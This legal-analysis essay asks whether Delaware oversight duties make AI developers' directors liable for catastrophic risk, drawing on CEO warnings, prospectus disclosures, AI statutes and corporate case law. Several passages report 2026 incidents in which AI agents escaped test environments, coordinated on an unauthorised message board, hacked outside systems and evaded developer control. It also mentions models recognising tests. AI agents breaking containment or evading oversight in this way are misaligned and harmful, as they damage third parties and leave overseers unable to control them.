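Some less famous statements come closer to being red flags. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence at least describes something missing inside the company, though it concerns systems that do not exist yet. The passages about testing in Anthropic's prospectus are stronger evidence. Besides the problem of models that recognise tests, the company disclosed, according to Hindustan Times, that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which may go unnoticed until after release. A director who signed the prospectus knew that testing might not work as a safeguard. If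 a model behaved well in tests and then caused a disaster after release, a plaintiff would do better to quote those passages than the 25 percent estimate.

### Why a higher number does not settle it

The size of the estimate may not matter. Even if a chief executive really believes there is a one in four chance of disaster, his board may not be obliged to change what it does.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, gives a sense of what the largest AI companies may be worth. A 1 percent chance of losing a company worth $1.4 trillion is an expected loss of $14 billion:

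0.01 × $1,400 billion = $14 billion

Suppose the safety team proposes a $1 billion programme that would cut the risk from 1 percent to half a percent. That would reduce the expected loss by $7 billion, so a board that turns it down without a good reason looks careless. At 25 percent, if "really badly" means losing the whole company, the expected loss is $350 billion and the case for spending more is overwhelming. Anthropic's shareholders might cite the company's statement, reported by Hindustan Times, that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July.

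How much precaution a sensible board would buy is a question about the duty of care, and an exculpation clause protects directors from damages for getting it wrong. In an oversight claim, the judge needs to know why the directors turned the programme down. They may never have calculated the expected loss, which is careless and might be grossly so. They may have calculated it and honestly concluded that the programme would not work. Or they may have accepted the safety team's figures, recognised that they had a duty to act, and dropped the proposal because it would delay a launch. The expected loss is $14 billion in all three cases, but only in the third did the directors act in bad faith, because they knowingly neglected their duty.

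A low probability does not protect directors either. If they know they are required to investigate a fault and decide not to, they may be acting in bad faith even if they think the fault has only a one in a thousand chance of causing harm.

Taking the risk can also benefit shareholders on average, for example if releasing a model would add $30 billion to the company's value and carries a 1 percent chance of destroying the company. This calculation excludes harm to anyone else, but an oversight claim also seeks to recover only the company's losses. Chandler wrote that businesses earn returns by taking on risk, and that losses, "even catastrophic losses", are not in themselves evidence of misconduct. He thought that judges working in hindsight could almost never tell whether directors had misjudged the odds or had judged them correctly and been unlucky.

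### The incidents of 2026

The escapes of AI agents in 2026 support a red-flag claim much better than any extinction estimate does, because they happened at particular companies and showed that particular controls had failed.

OpenAI announced on July 21 that a swarm of its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Hindustan Times reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks, and that Altman still called it "the most severe event we've seen" in September. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. A director who read those findings would know that the safeguards meant to isolate the agents had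 failed.

After the attack, Anthropic searched its own systems and found that its agents had broken out as well. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the breaches happened during wrongly configured tests going back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on fifteen systems. Hindustan Times reports that in June, OpenAI agents got into a government portal that held health data. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at the United Nations in September. OpenAI apologised for the breaches of Australian government websites.

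A red-flag claim depends on when the directors learned of an incident, and a shareholder would usually need board records to prove that date. The Australian breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but if OpenAI's directors first heard about it in September, they could not have treated it as a warning in July. The same goes for Anthropic's breaches in April. Once a company has published its own account of an incident, its directors can hardly claim not to have heard about it, so the public disclosures are most useful against a board that faces another escape later.

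Reuters counted more than fifteen incidents involving OpenAI in two months, far more than three in a year. Laster's objection in the mining case would still apply to a shareholder who simply added them up. Some of the disclosures were quite different. In one, agents had read public information on the websites of two American agencies, with no evidence of a security breach. In another, they had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The stronger complaint would leave those out and focus on agents escaping test environments that should have contained them, as happened at Hugging Face and again in September, when an OpenAI system escaped a secure environment and consulted an outside chatbot.

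How useful these incidents are also depends on what goes wrong next. If another swarm escapes from a test and disables a hospital network, the earlier escapes closely match the harm. If a terrorist instead uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the escapes are about as unrelated to the harm as Enron was to subprime mortgages. A prior incident can be smaller than the eventual disaster, but it should involve the same weakness.

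### How a general warning changes an incident report

The general warnings are more useful to a shareholder who can pair them with a specific incident. For example, a board might receive a one-page report in November 2026 that test agents reached an outside server over the weekend, that they took no customer data, and that engineers have corrected the configuration. A director could honestly read this as a minor technical fault that is already fixed.

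If he had read and agreed with Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet, he would find it much harder to say that the report seemed trivial, because it described a small example of that danger. The warning would matter for the same reason as the Clovis directors' alleged knowledge of the confirmation rule. Without that knowledge, they would have had no reason to see the word "Unconfirmed" on a slide as a problem.

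Even the Citigroup opinion partly supports this use of a warning. The shareholders had pointed out that several directors were financial experts. Chandler refused to hold experts to a higher standard, but added in a footnote that what a director "knows and understands" is relevant to whether he acted in bad faith. A public warning can be evidence of that understanding even if it is too vague to be a red flag.

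However, the warning has to concern the same kind of failure. Citigroup's shareholders argued that the Enron affair should have made the directors more alert, but they lost because Enron had nothing to do with subprime lending. Amodei's 25 percent estimate would add little to the November report, since someone can believe that AI may go badly without thinking that one misconfigured test is significant. His September warning about swarms would add a great deal because it concerns the same kind of failure as the report.

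A warning also has to come early enough to show what an executive understood at the relevant time. Amodei published that warning after the attack on Hugging Face, partly in response to the attack, so the warning cannot prove what anyone understood in July. It is much better evidence of how he would have understood a report that reached him in November.

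## Can directors be liable for a risk that no law forbids?

Training and selling a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. This is a serious obstacle for shareholders who blame the board for a disaster, because nearly all the oversight claims that have survived in Delaware involved a company that broke the law. Even if the directors read a specific report about a fault in their own company's controls, the shareholders may lose if no law required the directors to fix it. Delaware judges treat the danger that a lawful activity will turn out badly as business risk, and have never settled whether directors can be liable for failing to monitor it.

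### Lawful gambles at Goldman Sachs

The investment bank Goldman Sachs took very large risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Trading and investing grew from 43 percent of its revenue in 1999 to more than 76 percent in 2007, when it had a leverage ratio of 25 to 1. From 2007 to 2009 it paid its staff between 36 and 48 percent of net revenue each year. Shareholders argued that this encouraged employees to gamble, since employees shared in the gains while shareholders bore the losses. They also said that Goldman would have gone bankrupt without government help and cash from the investor Warren Buffett.

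Glasscock (2011), in *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, separated the alleged lawbreaking from the business risk. The alleged lawbreaking involved only the Abacus deal. Goldman had sold clients a mortgage investment without disclosing that a hedge fund manager who had helped choose the mortgages was betting against them. It later paid a $535 million penalty and gave up $15 million in profits. Glasscock thought that one such deal did not suggest that the directors had ignored warnings. The bank's other trades, including its own bets against the mortgage market, were lawful, and he held that "legal, if risky" actions within management's discretion are not red flags.

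If he is right, a report to an AI developer's board that the company is about to train a much more powerful model is not a red flag either, no matter how frightening the directors find it.

Glasscock did not decide whether directors have a duty to monitor business risk. But he wrote that such a duty, if it exists, cannot allow a judge to decide how much risk was appropriate. Like Chandler in the Citigroup case, he thought that weighing risk against return was a job for the directors shareholders elect, not for judges. He also worried that shareholders would get around exculpation clauses by presenting carelessness as disloyalty.

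In a footnote, he wrote that if such a claim exists, a shareholder would have to prove that the board consciously failed to set up any system for monitoring risk, or consciously ignored signs that employees were taking "facially improper" risks. Risks that merely look "bone-headed" in hindsight would not be enough. He did not explain what could make a lawful risk facially improper.

His reasoning is about people who chose to invest and share in the profits. It is much less convincing as a reason to let a company endanger strangers, who get no return for the risk. But strangers' losses do not count in a derivative suit.

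### What SolarWinds left open

Glasscock heard a case closer to AI eleven years later. SolarWinds sold software that needed access to its customers' computer systems. Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to its main product, which gave them access to the systems of customers who installed the updates. The attack, discovered in December 2020, affected up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds shares lost almost 40 percent of their value.

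The board had a poor record of overseeing cybersecurity. According to the shareholders, the full board never discussed the subject in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. One committee received a briefing in February 2019, but a follow-up apparently planned for January 2020 never happened. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

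In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for online service providers, but he dismissed the claim. The board had assigned oversight of cybersecurity to two working committees, and one of them had discussed the subject. Nobody alleged that the directors knew about the password, and SolarWinds had not broken any law. The shareholders cited guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock replied that the commission's guidance concerned what companies disclose rather than how they protect their systems, and that the shareholders had not claimed the exchange's guide was binding.

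Much of the written guidance on AI safety is also not legally binding. Stanford Law School notes that the best-known American framework for managing AI risk, from the standards agency NIST, is voluntary. A court might use it to judge whether a board's monitoring was reasonable, but a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

Glasscock left three questions open. He wrote that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability "based solely on failure to monitor business risk", but that one could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. He doubted, without deciding, that a board is connected closely enough to a crime outsiders commit against the company for oversight liability to apply. He assumed, also without deciding, that directors have a known duty to act on cybersecurity. He did not need to settle these questions because the shareholders had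 not pleaded facts suggesting bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court (2023) affirmed his decision in a brief order that adopted his reasons and did not answer the questions.

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from Harvard's Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could fit Glasscock's extreme hypothetical because some of its risks are so extreme. But his hypothetical involved directors who act in bad faith, and the size of the danger does not establish bad faith. The post also cites SolarWinds for a category of mission-critical risks outside positive law, although Glasscock expressly declined to decide how far the doctrine extends to such risks.

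A better candidate would be a board whose own experts report that a new model will probably ruin the company. The directors believe the report but release the model anyway, because they want to be remembered as the first to do it. Even if the release were legal, the directors would be acting for a purpose other than the company's interests. That is the first of the three kinds of bad faith in the Disney decision, and it does not depend on any statute. A chief executive's estimate of the chance of disaster would be valuable evidence in that case if it were about that model.

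### Breaking the law for profit

Judges defer much less to a board once the company has broken the law. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued the directors and officers for failing to make the company obey safety rules. Massey then agreed to merge with a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, and the shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the deal because Alpha would acquire their claims without paying for them.

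To rule on that request, Strine (2011) had to assess the strength of the claims in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, and he thought they would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware allows companies to pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so a director cannot be loyal to a company while "knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law", even if the violation makes money. Directors may accept a small risk of disaster from running a mine lawfully, but they may not skip proper ventilation because paying the fines is cheaper.

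Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had openly shown contempt for the safety regulators. In 2005 he told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything except "run coal". His example was building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. Days later he wrote that people had misunderstood him and that he did not put profits ahead of safety. In 2009 he told a crowd that the idea that politicians cared more about miners' safety than Massey did was "as silly as global warming".

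Strine considered these remarks alongside the company's record and did not treat them as a breach of duty in themselves. Massey had pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that killed two miners, and had agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had polluted water. A jury had awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said the company fired him for reporting violations. In 2009, federal regulators issued 10,653 safety citations and orders against Massey. Given that history, Blankenship's attitude helped support an inference that management was deliberately breaking the rules.

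Blankenship's attitude also counted against the other directors, because they knew about the violations and his hostility to the regulators and still left him in charge. They had a safety committee and a programme for finding hazards, which would often be enough to defeat an oversight claim, but Strine thought it plausible that they were not making a real effort to oversee safety.

The judge still refused to block the merger, and he warned that the directors might win at trial. The Court of Chancery later dismissed the claims before trial, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, because the shareholders had lost their right to sue when the merger ended their ownership of Massey shares. No court ruled on whether Blankenship or the other directors had acted in bad faith.

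The parallel between Blankenship and AI executives is imperfect. Blankenship mocked the people who enforced safety law, while Amodei has asked for outside evaluators and Altman has agreed to accept them. Opposing regulation is also different from what Blankenship did. Strine wrote that directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, so long as they try to obey it in the meantime. Altman was therefore free to oppose government approval of AI when he spoke to Congress.

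An executive's public warning of catastrophe becomes more useful to a shareholder suing the board after the company has broken a safety law. Don Blankenship, who ran the coal company Massey Energy, could at least argue that he thought the rules did nothing for miners. An executive who has told the public that AI could kill people will find it harder to dismiss a rule against that danger as pointless.

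### Should the duty reach harms that are legal?

Law professors have debated this mostly in connection with environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Roy Shapira wants courts to ask whether a risk is critical to the company's success, even if no law forbids it. In *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties* (2022), he argues that overseeing risk is the board's job, and that a company can lose staff, investors and customers over conduct that no statute punishes. He cites several 2021 rulings in which Delaware judges were willing to fault directors for putting short-term profit ahead of consumers' safety or privacy, even where the company had complied with regulations. He also thinks personal liability makes it harder for senior managers to stay wilfully ignorant. Under his test, model safety would almost certainly count as critical for an AI developer.

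Stephen Bainbridge, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is the best-known opponent of extending Caremark to ESG oversight. In the original Caremark opinion, Allen said that boards need information about "business performance" as well as compliance with the law. Bainbridge (2021), in *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight*, concedes this, so he cannot rest his case on precedent alone. As his title suggests, he thinks the doctrine was a mistake from the start and that extending it would make things worse. He told Corporate Board Member, in *When ESG Meets Delaware Law*, that Caremark "keeps getting bigger and bigger". The Legal 500's *Preserving Directors' Business Judgment Despite Encroaching ESG Mandates*, written by a group of practising lawyers, argues that ESG is too vague for a judge to decide in retrospect whether a board oversaw it well enough,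 and that directors afraid of lawsuits would spend their time documenting compliance instead of running an enterprising business.

Shapira is not persuaded that a broader duty would burden board discussions or take power away from directors. But he accepts that hindsight is a bigger problem when no law applies, and he wants judges to take more care in those cases. This concession is very important for AI. Without a rule written before the disaster to compare the company's conduct with, a judge has to decide afterward how much caution would have been enough, when almost any amount will look like too little.

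The SolarWinds ruling also poses a problem for Shapira's test. Glasscock agreed that the risk was mission critical but dismissed the case. He thought the absence of a law made it harder to infer bad faith from a missing control. He also described the 2021 ruling against Boeing's directors, which followed two fatal crashes, as a case about failing to monitor compliance with aviation safety regulations. If he is right, that ruling does little to extend the duty beyond legal compliance.

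Elizabeth Pollman, another law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) that the duty of good faith serves a public purpose, keeping companies obedient to the law. That would explain why judges hesitate to hold directors liable when a company has obeyed it. In *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together*, Strine, Smith and Steel (2021) advise boards to treat ESG as an extension of legal compliance, since a company that aims to do more than the legal minimum is less likely to fall below it. This is sensible advice for directors, but it doesn't help a shareholder sue a board that aimed only for the minimum and met it.

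Glasscock's view is the safer guide to what a Delaware judge would do, although Shapira's may be the better policy for a technology that develops faster than legislators act. A shareholder suing an AI company's directors should therefore look for a law that the company broke.

### What the new AI statutes require

Laws addressing catastrophic AI risk now exist. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) says that AI regulation gives directors no baseline level of compliance that would let them feel confident they had done enough. The article is concerned with companies that use AI tools. The largest AI developers do have a baseline, although they write much of it themselves.

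California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

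This definition is much more precise than the executives' warnings. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is too vague to match it, but his September 2026 warning about swarms of agents matches it quite well, because the damage he feared was far above $1 billion.

Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As Stanford Law School notes, the framework must cover the danger that models will evade the company's internal oversight, and developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An experimental model can therefore create legal duties before its public release. The statute also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

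Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks out of a test without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might not qualify, so a board should not assume that an incident is minor just because the company did not have to report it.

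Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A shareholder cannot sue under the law but can use a violation to show that a Delaware claim is about lawbreaking rather than business risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. In an oversight case, the audits could matter more than the fines, because directors who receive an auditor's finding that the company is not following its framework have been warned of a specific breach.

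The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. A company that follows a weak framework could satisfy California but still break European law by leaving a serious risk unmitigated. The maximum fine is also far higher, at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is:

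0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

Delaware judges would probably count a knowing breach of European law as disloyal. In the Massey opinion, Strine relied partly on an earlier Delaware case about bribes for government permits in Brazil.

### When agents break into other people's computers

An older law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may apply to the kind of incident that companies disclosed in 2026. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to intentionally damage a computer by sending it harmful code. Some victims can also sue for their losses.

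Intent would be hard to prove. An engineer who starts a test in what he believes is a sealed environment does not intend to enter someone else's computer, and no court has settled whether an AI agent's apparent purpose counts as its developer's intent. The first escape may therefore be an accident rather than a crime. If the directors learn that agents in a particular kind of test keep breaking into outside systems and let the tests continue unchanged, prosecutors would have a better argument that the company intended the next intrusion, though they would still have to show more than carelessness.

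One of Glasscock's doubts about SolarWinds also doesn't apply when an AI developer's own agents hack another company. He stressed that SolarWinds was the victim of a crime, as the hotel company Marriott had been in an earlier data breach case. But if criminals misuse the developer's model, its lawyers could still argue that outsiders caused the harm, and a shareholder would want to find a duty whose breach made the misuse possible.

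### From a published framework to an oversight claim

Imagine a large developer that has promised in its published framework to test its most capable hacking agents only on machines that are not connected to the internet. In March, the head of security sends the board's safety committee a memo saying that engineers have skipped this step in twenty recent tests because it slows them down. She attaches the relevant page of the framework and recommends stopping the tests until the machines are disconnected. The whole board discusses her memo and takes no action because stopping would delay a launch. In May, an agent escapes from one of these tests and shuts down a hospital network, which costs the company $3 billion.

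Before SB 53, the directors could have said that the framework was a voluntary policy and that they were weighing speed against safety, as Goldman's directors had weighed risk against profit. But the statute requires a large developer to follow its framework, so the memo now describes a continuing violation of law. The directors knew about the violation and let it continue to launch sooner. That is very close to what Strine described in Massey, and it fits Disney's definition of bad faith as an intentional failure to act in the face of a known duty.

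The small penalty does not protect the directors. California could demand at most $20 million for the twenty tests, even if each were a separate violation. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to break the law and pay that penalty, even if the delay they avoid would cost $200 million. In the derivative suit, the shareholder would seek the $3 billion that the company lost in the escape, and would have to show that skipping the isolation step caused that loss.

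The claim weakens if any part of the story changes. If the security chief told only the chief executive, the shareholder would have to prove that the other directors knew. If the board ordered a fix that failed, it probably acted in good faith. The directors might also say they believed the framework allowed exceptions, and vague wording in the framework would make that easier to believe. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A board that openly dropped the isolation rule in March might have stayed within California law, and the danger would again be a business risk unless another law forbade it.

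Stanford Law School advises companies' lawyers to present the safety of self-modifying AI to the board as a compliance obligation rather than a business risk. A developer covered by SB 53 has less choice about the label, because breaching its framework is illegal whatever the company calls it. For risks that no statute covers, following the advice would probably make a board take safety more seriously, but it could not create a legal duty.

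In a claim like this, the chief executive's public warnings would only help show how he understood the memo.

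## Whose knowledge does a chief executive's statement prove?

Suppose a chief executive tells a television interviewer that AI agents may soon slip out of their makers' control. A year later, his own company's agents escape its control, causing heavy losses, and a shareholder sues the whole board. The interview is strong evidence that the chief executive knew about the danger. To hold the other directors liable, the shareholder must also prove that they knew about it, and that each of them understood that doing nothing would breach a duty. They probably saw or heard about the interview, so it is slight evidence that they knew about the danger. It is hardly any evidence that they knew of a duty, because people often discuss dangers without supposing that the law requires them to act.

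### One director at a time

Bad faith is a state of mind, and it can differ among directors of the same company. One may have read a report that another never received. Delaware judges therefore examine each director individually. They also do so because the rule on demand futility requires the shareholder to disqualify at least half of the board. For each director and each claim, the judge asks whether the director profited personally from the misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or is too close to somebody who profited or faces such liability.

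Laster (2023), in *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters’ Pension Trust Fund v. Walton*, did this analysis for Walmart, which had agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle lawsuits over its opioid sales. In 2011 the company had promised the Drug Enforcement Administration to run a proper compliance system in its pharmacies for four years. The shareholders alleged that the directors knew Walmart was breaking that promise. The board had twelve members, so the shareholders had to disqualify six. Laster counted seventy-two combinations of three legal theories, three kinds of misconduct and eight accused directors, which would be "painful to write and even more painful to read". He merged the theories but still considered each director separately.

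Laster concluded that five of them faced a substantial risk of liability over the broken promise, because each had attended meetings or received reports that showed Walmart falling behind. The sixth, Steuart Walton, joined the board in 2016, after the agreement had expired, and the shareholders had no case against him over it. Laster disqualified him only because his uncle and his cousin's husband were among the five. By the same reasoning, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, cannot be liable for what the directors did about the Hugging Face attack before he arrived, no matter how grim his own predictions are.

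The shareholders lost the part of the case about Walmart's wholesale business. When a pharmacy ordered suspiciously large quantities of opioids, Walmart shipped them up to a fixed limit and passed the rest of the order to another distributor. Laster said this "seems like a blatant violation" of federal law, but the shareholders had not shown that any director knew about it.

The rest of the case never reached trial. Laster approved a $123 million settlement in December 2024, according to Berman Tabacco (2025), a law firm for one of the shareholders. No court decided whether any Walmart director had acted in bad faith, so Laster's 2023 opinion shows only what is enough to infer a director's knowledge at the start of a case.

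### How the other directors come to know

Agency law generally treats what a chief executive learns on the job as known to his company, but it does not treat what the company knows as known to every director. Laster acknowledged that the Court of Chancery has sometimes refused to presume that officers and directors share information with the rest of the board. But a shareholder can establish an inference that they did, for example by showing that particular officers had the important facts and reported to particular directors.

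Board papers are the best evidence of what directors knew. In January 2012 two Walmart committees received a memo stating that "compliance issues remain unresolved". It described a five-year plan still in preparation, so Walmart could not expect to comply until about two years after its agreement with the drug agency ran out. The memo listed Robson Walton, the chairman, as a recipient. A later internal assessment, marked "Board informed", recorded that Walmart had no system for catching suspicious orders. An AI company's shareholder would learn far more about what its directors knew from a similar note on a safety report than from another interview with its chief executive.

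Missing records can also help shareholders. Walmart certified that it had produced every required record, so Laster inferred that a business discussion had not happened if it should have left a record and there was none. Heavy redactions also hurt the directors, because he had to assume that the hidden passages might favour the shareholders, though he drew no such conclusions from material withheld as confidential legal advice. A shareholder of an AI developer could ask for the minutes of the first board meeting after a famous warning. Altman has said that pacing the frontier was a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in the weeks before Amodei's essay. If the topic does not appear in the minutes from those weeks, either the directors were not part of those discussions or nobody wrote them down.

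A company's own publications vary widely in how well they prove what its directors knew. If the directors voted to adopt a safety framework, they can hardly deny knowing its main promises. A technical report that a research team posted online proves much less about what an outside director knew, even if thousands of engineers read it.

Wide publicity can sometimes take the place of an internal memo as evidence of what directors knew. Laster called the first crash of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner "a blazing red flag" and noted that the directors needed no internal reporting system to learn about it. A judge would probably infer just as readily that Anthropic's directors had heard about Amodei's 25 percent estimate, but such a general estimate is a much weaker warning than a crash.

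A signature on a securities filing connects each director to the text more directly. Federal law requires at least a majority of the board to sign the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Directors can also be personally liable to investors for false statements in it unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a strong incentive to read it. In Anthropic's case that was a lot of reading. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, includes a count of about 69,800 words in the risk section, against 15,600 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, it would take:

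69,800 ÷ 250 ≈ 279 minutes, or more than four and a half hours

A director's signature adds little evidence that he knew about the phrase on existential risks, because newspapers quoted it so widely that he could not plausibly have missed it. The signature adds more for passages that attracted less attention, which he could plausibly have missed. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned that models helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. If Anthropic later releases a model without finishing its tests, a shareholder could use the signatures to argue that the directors knew why unfinished tests were dangerous.

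### Knowing about the duty

Walmart had made a promise to a regulator that would expire on a set date. Its directors had that promise in front of them, along with reports that the company was not keeping it. Laster could therefore infer that they knew they were neglecting a duty as well as running a risk. A public warning about AI contains no comparable promise or report of a breach.

Legal advice can defeat this part of the case even when the directors know everything else. Steven Reinemund, an outside director and former head of PepsiCo, had received the same reports as the chairman. Laster found "reluctantly" that Reinemund too faced a substantial risk of liability, and wondered why someone with his record would ignore such reports. Laster suggested that Walmart's lawyers might have advised that the agreement required only substantial compliance, which Walmart had achieved. Reinemund might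 then be fully protected, because Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on expert advice. But if the lawyers had said that Walmart was breaking the agreement and would probably get away with it, directors who accepted that advice and did nothing would have acted in bad faith.

The same distinction would matter at an AI developer that skips a safety test promised in its published framework. Suppose one director fully agrees with Amodei's September warning, but the company's lawyers wrongly convince her that the framework allows exceptions. She knows about the danger but not that the company is breaking the law. Another director thinks that talk of catastrophe is nonsense. The lawyers tell him privately that skipping the test violates California's SB 53 but that the attorney general is unlikely to find out, and he votes to continue. Only he is acting in bad faith, and the chief executive's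 warnings would not be useful evidence against either director.

### The chief executive as an officer

Most chief executives are both directors and officers, and officers have their own oversight duties. Vice Chancellor Laster established those duties in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, who allegedly ignored signs of sexual harassment. Fairhurst argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight. Laster disagreed, partly because officers run the company from day to day and directors depend on them for information.

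An officer's oversight duty generally covers his own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. An officer must try in good faith to have a system that brings him information about his area, and he must deal with red flags or report them upward. He may also have to speak up about a very serious red flag outside his area. An oversight claim against an officer, like one against a director, requires bad faith.

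The duty to report upward could keep a chief executive in a lawsuit if he tells a conference audience more about a danger than he tells his own directors. Two of Walmart's compliance officers remained defendants partly because they might not have told the board enough about the company's failures. Matera writes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that officers need not guarantee that technology works, but must ensure that credible warnings go up the hierarchy. He notes that extending oversight duties to officers "remains debated".

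Even a valid claim against an officer can fail if shareholders don't show that the directors are unable to decide fairly whether to sue. The Delaware Court of Chancery later dismissed the claim against Fairhurst for this reason, after it had already dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors. A chief executive is therefore safer from a derivative suit when the other directors have behaved well.

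That protection is weaker if the directors are not independent of the chief executive. Laster doubted that Walmart's chief executive could fairly consider suing members of the founding family, because they controlled the company and he owed them his job. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving its founders largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of shares. A shareholder could cite that arrangement to challenge a director's independence, but Delaware judges usually want more than proof that a powerful shareholder chose the director.

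If the disaster bankrupts the company, a trustee takes over its legal claims and can sue the chief executive without asking the old board.

### Carelessness that the charter does not excuse

Exculpation clauses, which protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, protect officers much less. Delaware did not allow these clauses to cover officers until 2022. The amended law lets a company protect its chief executive and other senior officers from such damages only when shareholders sue for harm done directly to themselves. The protection does not apply when the company sues, or when a shareholder brings a derivative suit on its behalf.

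Suppose a chief executive and an outside director both approve a model's release without opening the safety report, and the model causes a disaster that the report had predicted. A judge decides that both were grossly negligent but neither acted in bad faith. The outside director pays nothing, because the charter protects her. The chief executive could owe damages for what he did as an officer, even though he also voted as a director.

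The executive's public warnings would make gross negligence easier to prove, because it depends partly on how obvious the danger was. If he has said in public that AI agents might take over the internet, he has less excuse for not opening a report about them. The outside director may have heard the same warnings, but she would be less exposed to liability because the shareholder would still need to prove that she acted in bad faith.

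An oversight claim against an officer still requires proof of bad faith, so a shareholder relying on gross negligence should challenge something the chief executive did in running the company, such as approving the release. Gross negligence is also hard to prove. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Dismisses Director Oversight Claims Related to Mission Critical Risk* notes that the standard for Delaware directors and officers is more demanding than criminal negligence.

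### Getting the words into evidence

A shareholder can quote an interview in his complaint. The rules of evidence matter later, especially the rule against hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. Delaware, like the federal courts, does not apply the rule to a party's own statement when an opponent uses it against him. If Amodei is a defendant, a shareholder can therefore use his interviews and essays against him.

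Amodei does not speak for the other directors personally, so a shareholder generally cannot use his words against them in the same way. But the shareholder can use his words to show that the directors had been warned. If a mechanic tells a delivery company's owner that a van's brakes are failing, the remark is hearsay when a lawyer offers it to prove that the brakes were failing, but not when the lawyer offers it to prove that the owner had notice, because then it matters only that she heard it. For the same reason, a shareholder could use the 25 percent estimate to show notice without proving that it was right, but would still need evidence that each director had heard it.

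The prospectus is easier to use against the directors who signed it, because a statement that a party adopts can be used against him as his own. Hubinger's posts are harder to use against the directors. An employee's remarks about his work can count as the company's statements, but in a derivative suit the shareholder's case is against the directors, and the company is the alleged victim. The posts would work best as proof that the directors were on notice, if they had read them.

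News reports cause a separate problem because an article that quotes Amodei is itself an out-of-court statement that he said those words. Using a recording or asking him about the quotation under oath avoids this problem.

### What did he mean?

Early in a case, the judge has to read an ambiguous warning in the shareholder's favour. But Laster noted in the Walmart opinion that if a complaint relies on a document, the defendants can show the judge the whole document to prevent the shareholder from taking words out of context. A shareholder who quotes Amodei's 25 percent would have to address the 75 percent in the same answer. At trial, the judge would have to decide what Amodei meant.

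A chief executive's warning, on the most damaging reading, means that he sincerely thought a disaster was fairly likely. That proves he knew about the danger, but not that he was willing to let it happen. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodies an AI company's prospectus in which management considers the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission". A real sentence like that would be extremely useful to a shareholder, but none of the executives' published warnings comes close to it.

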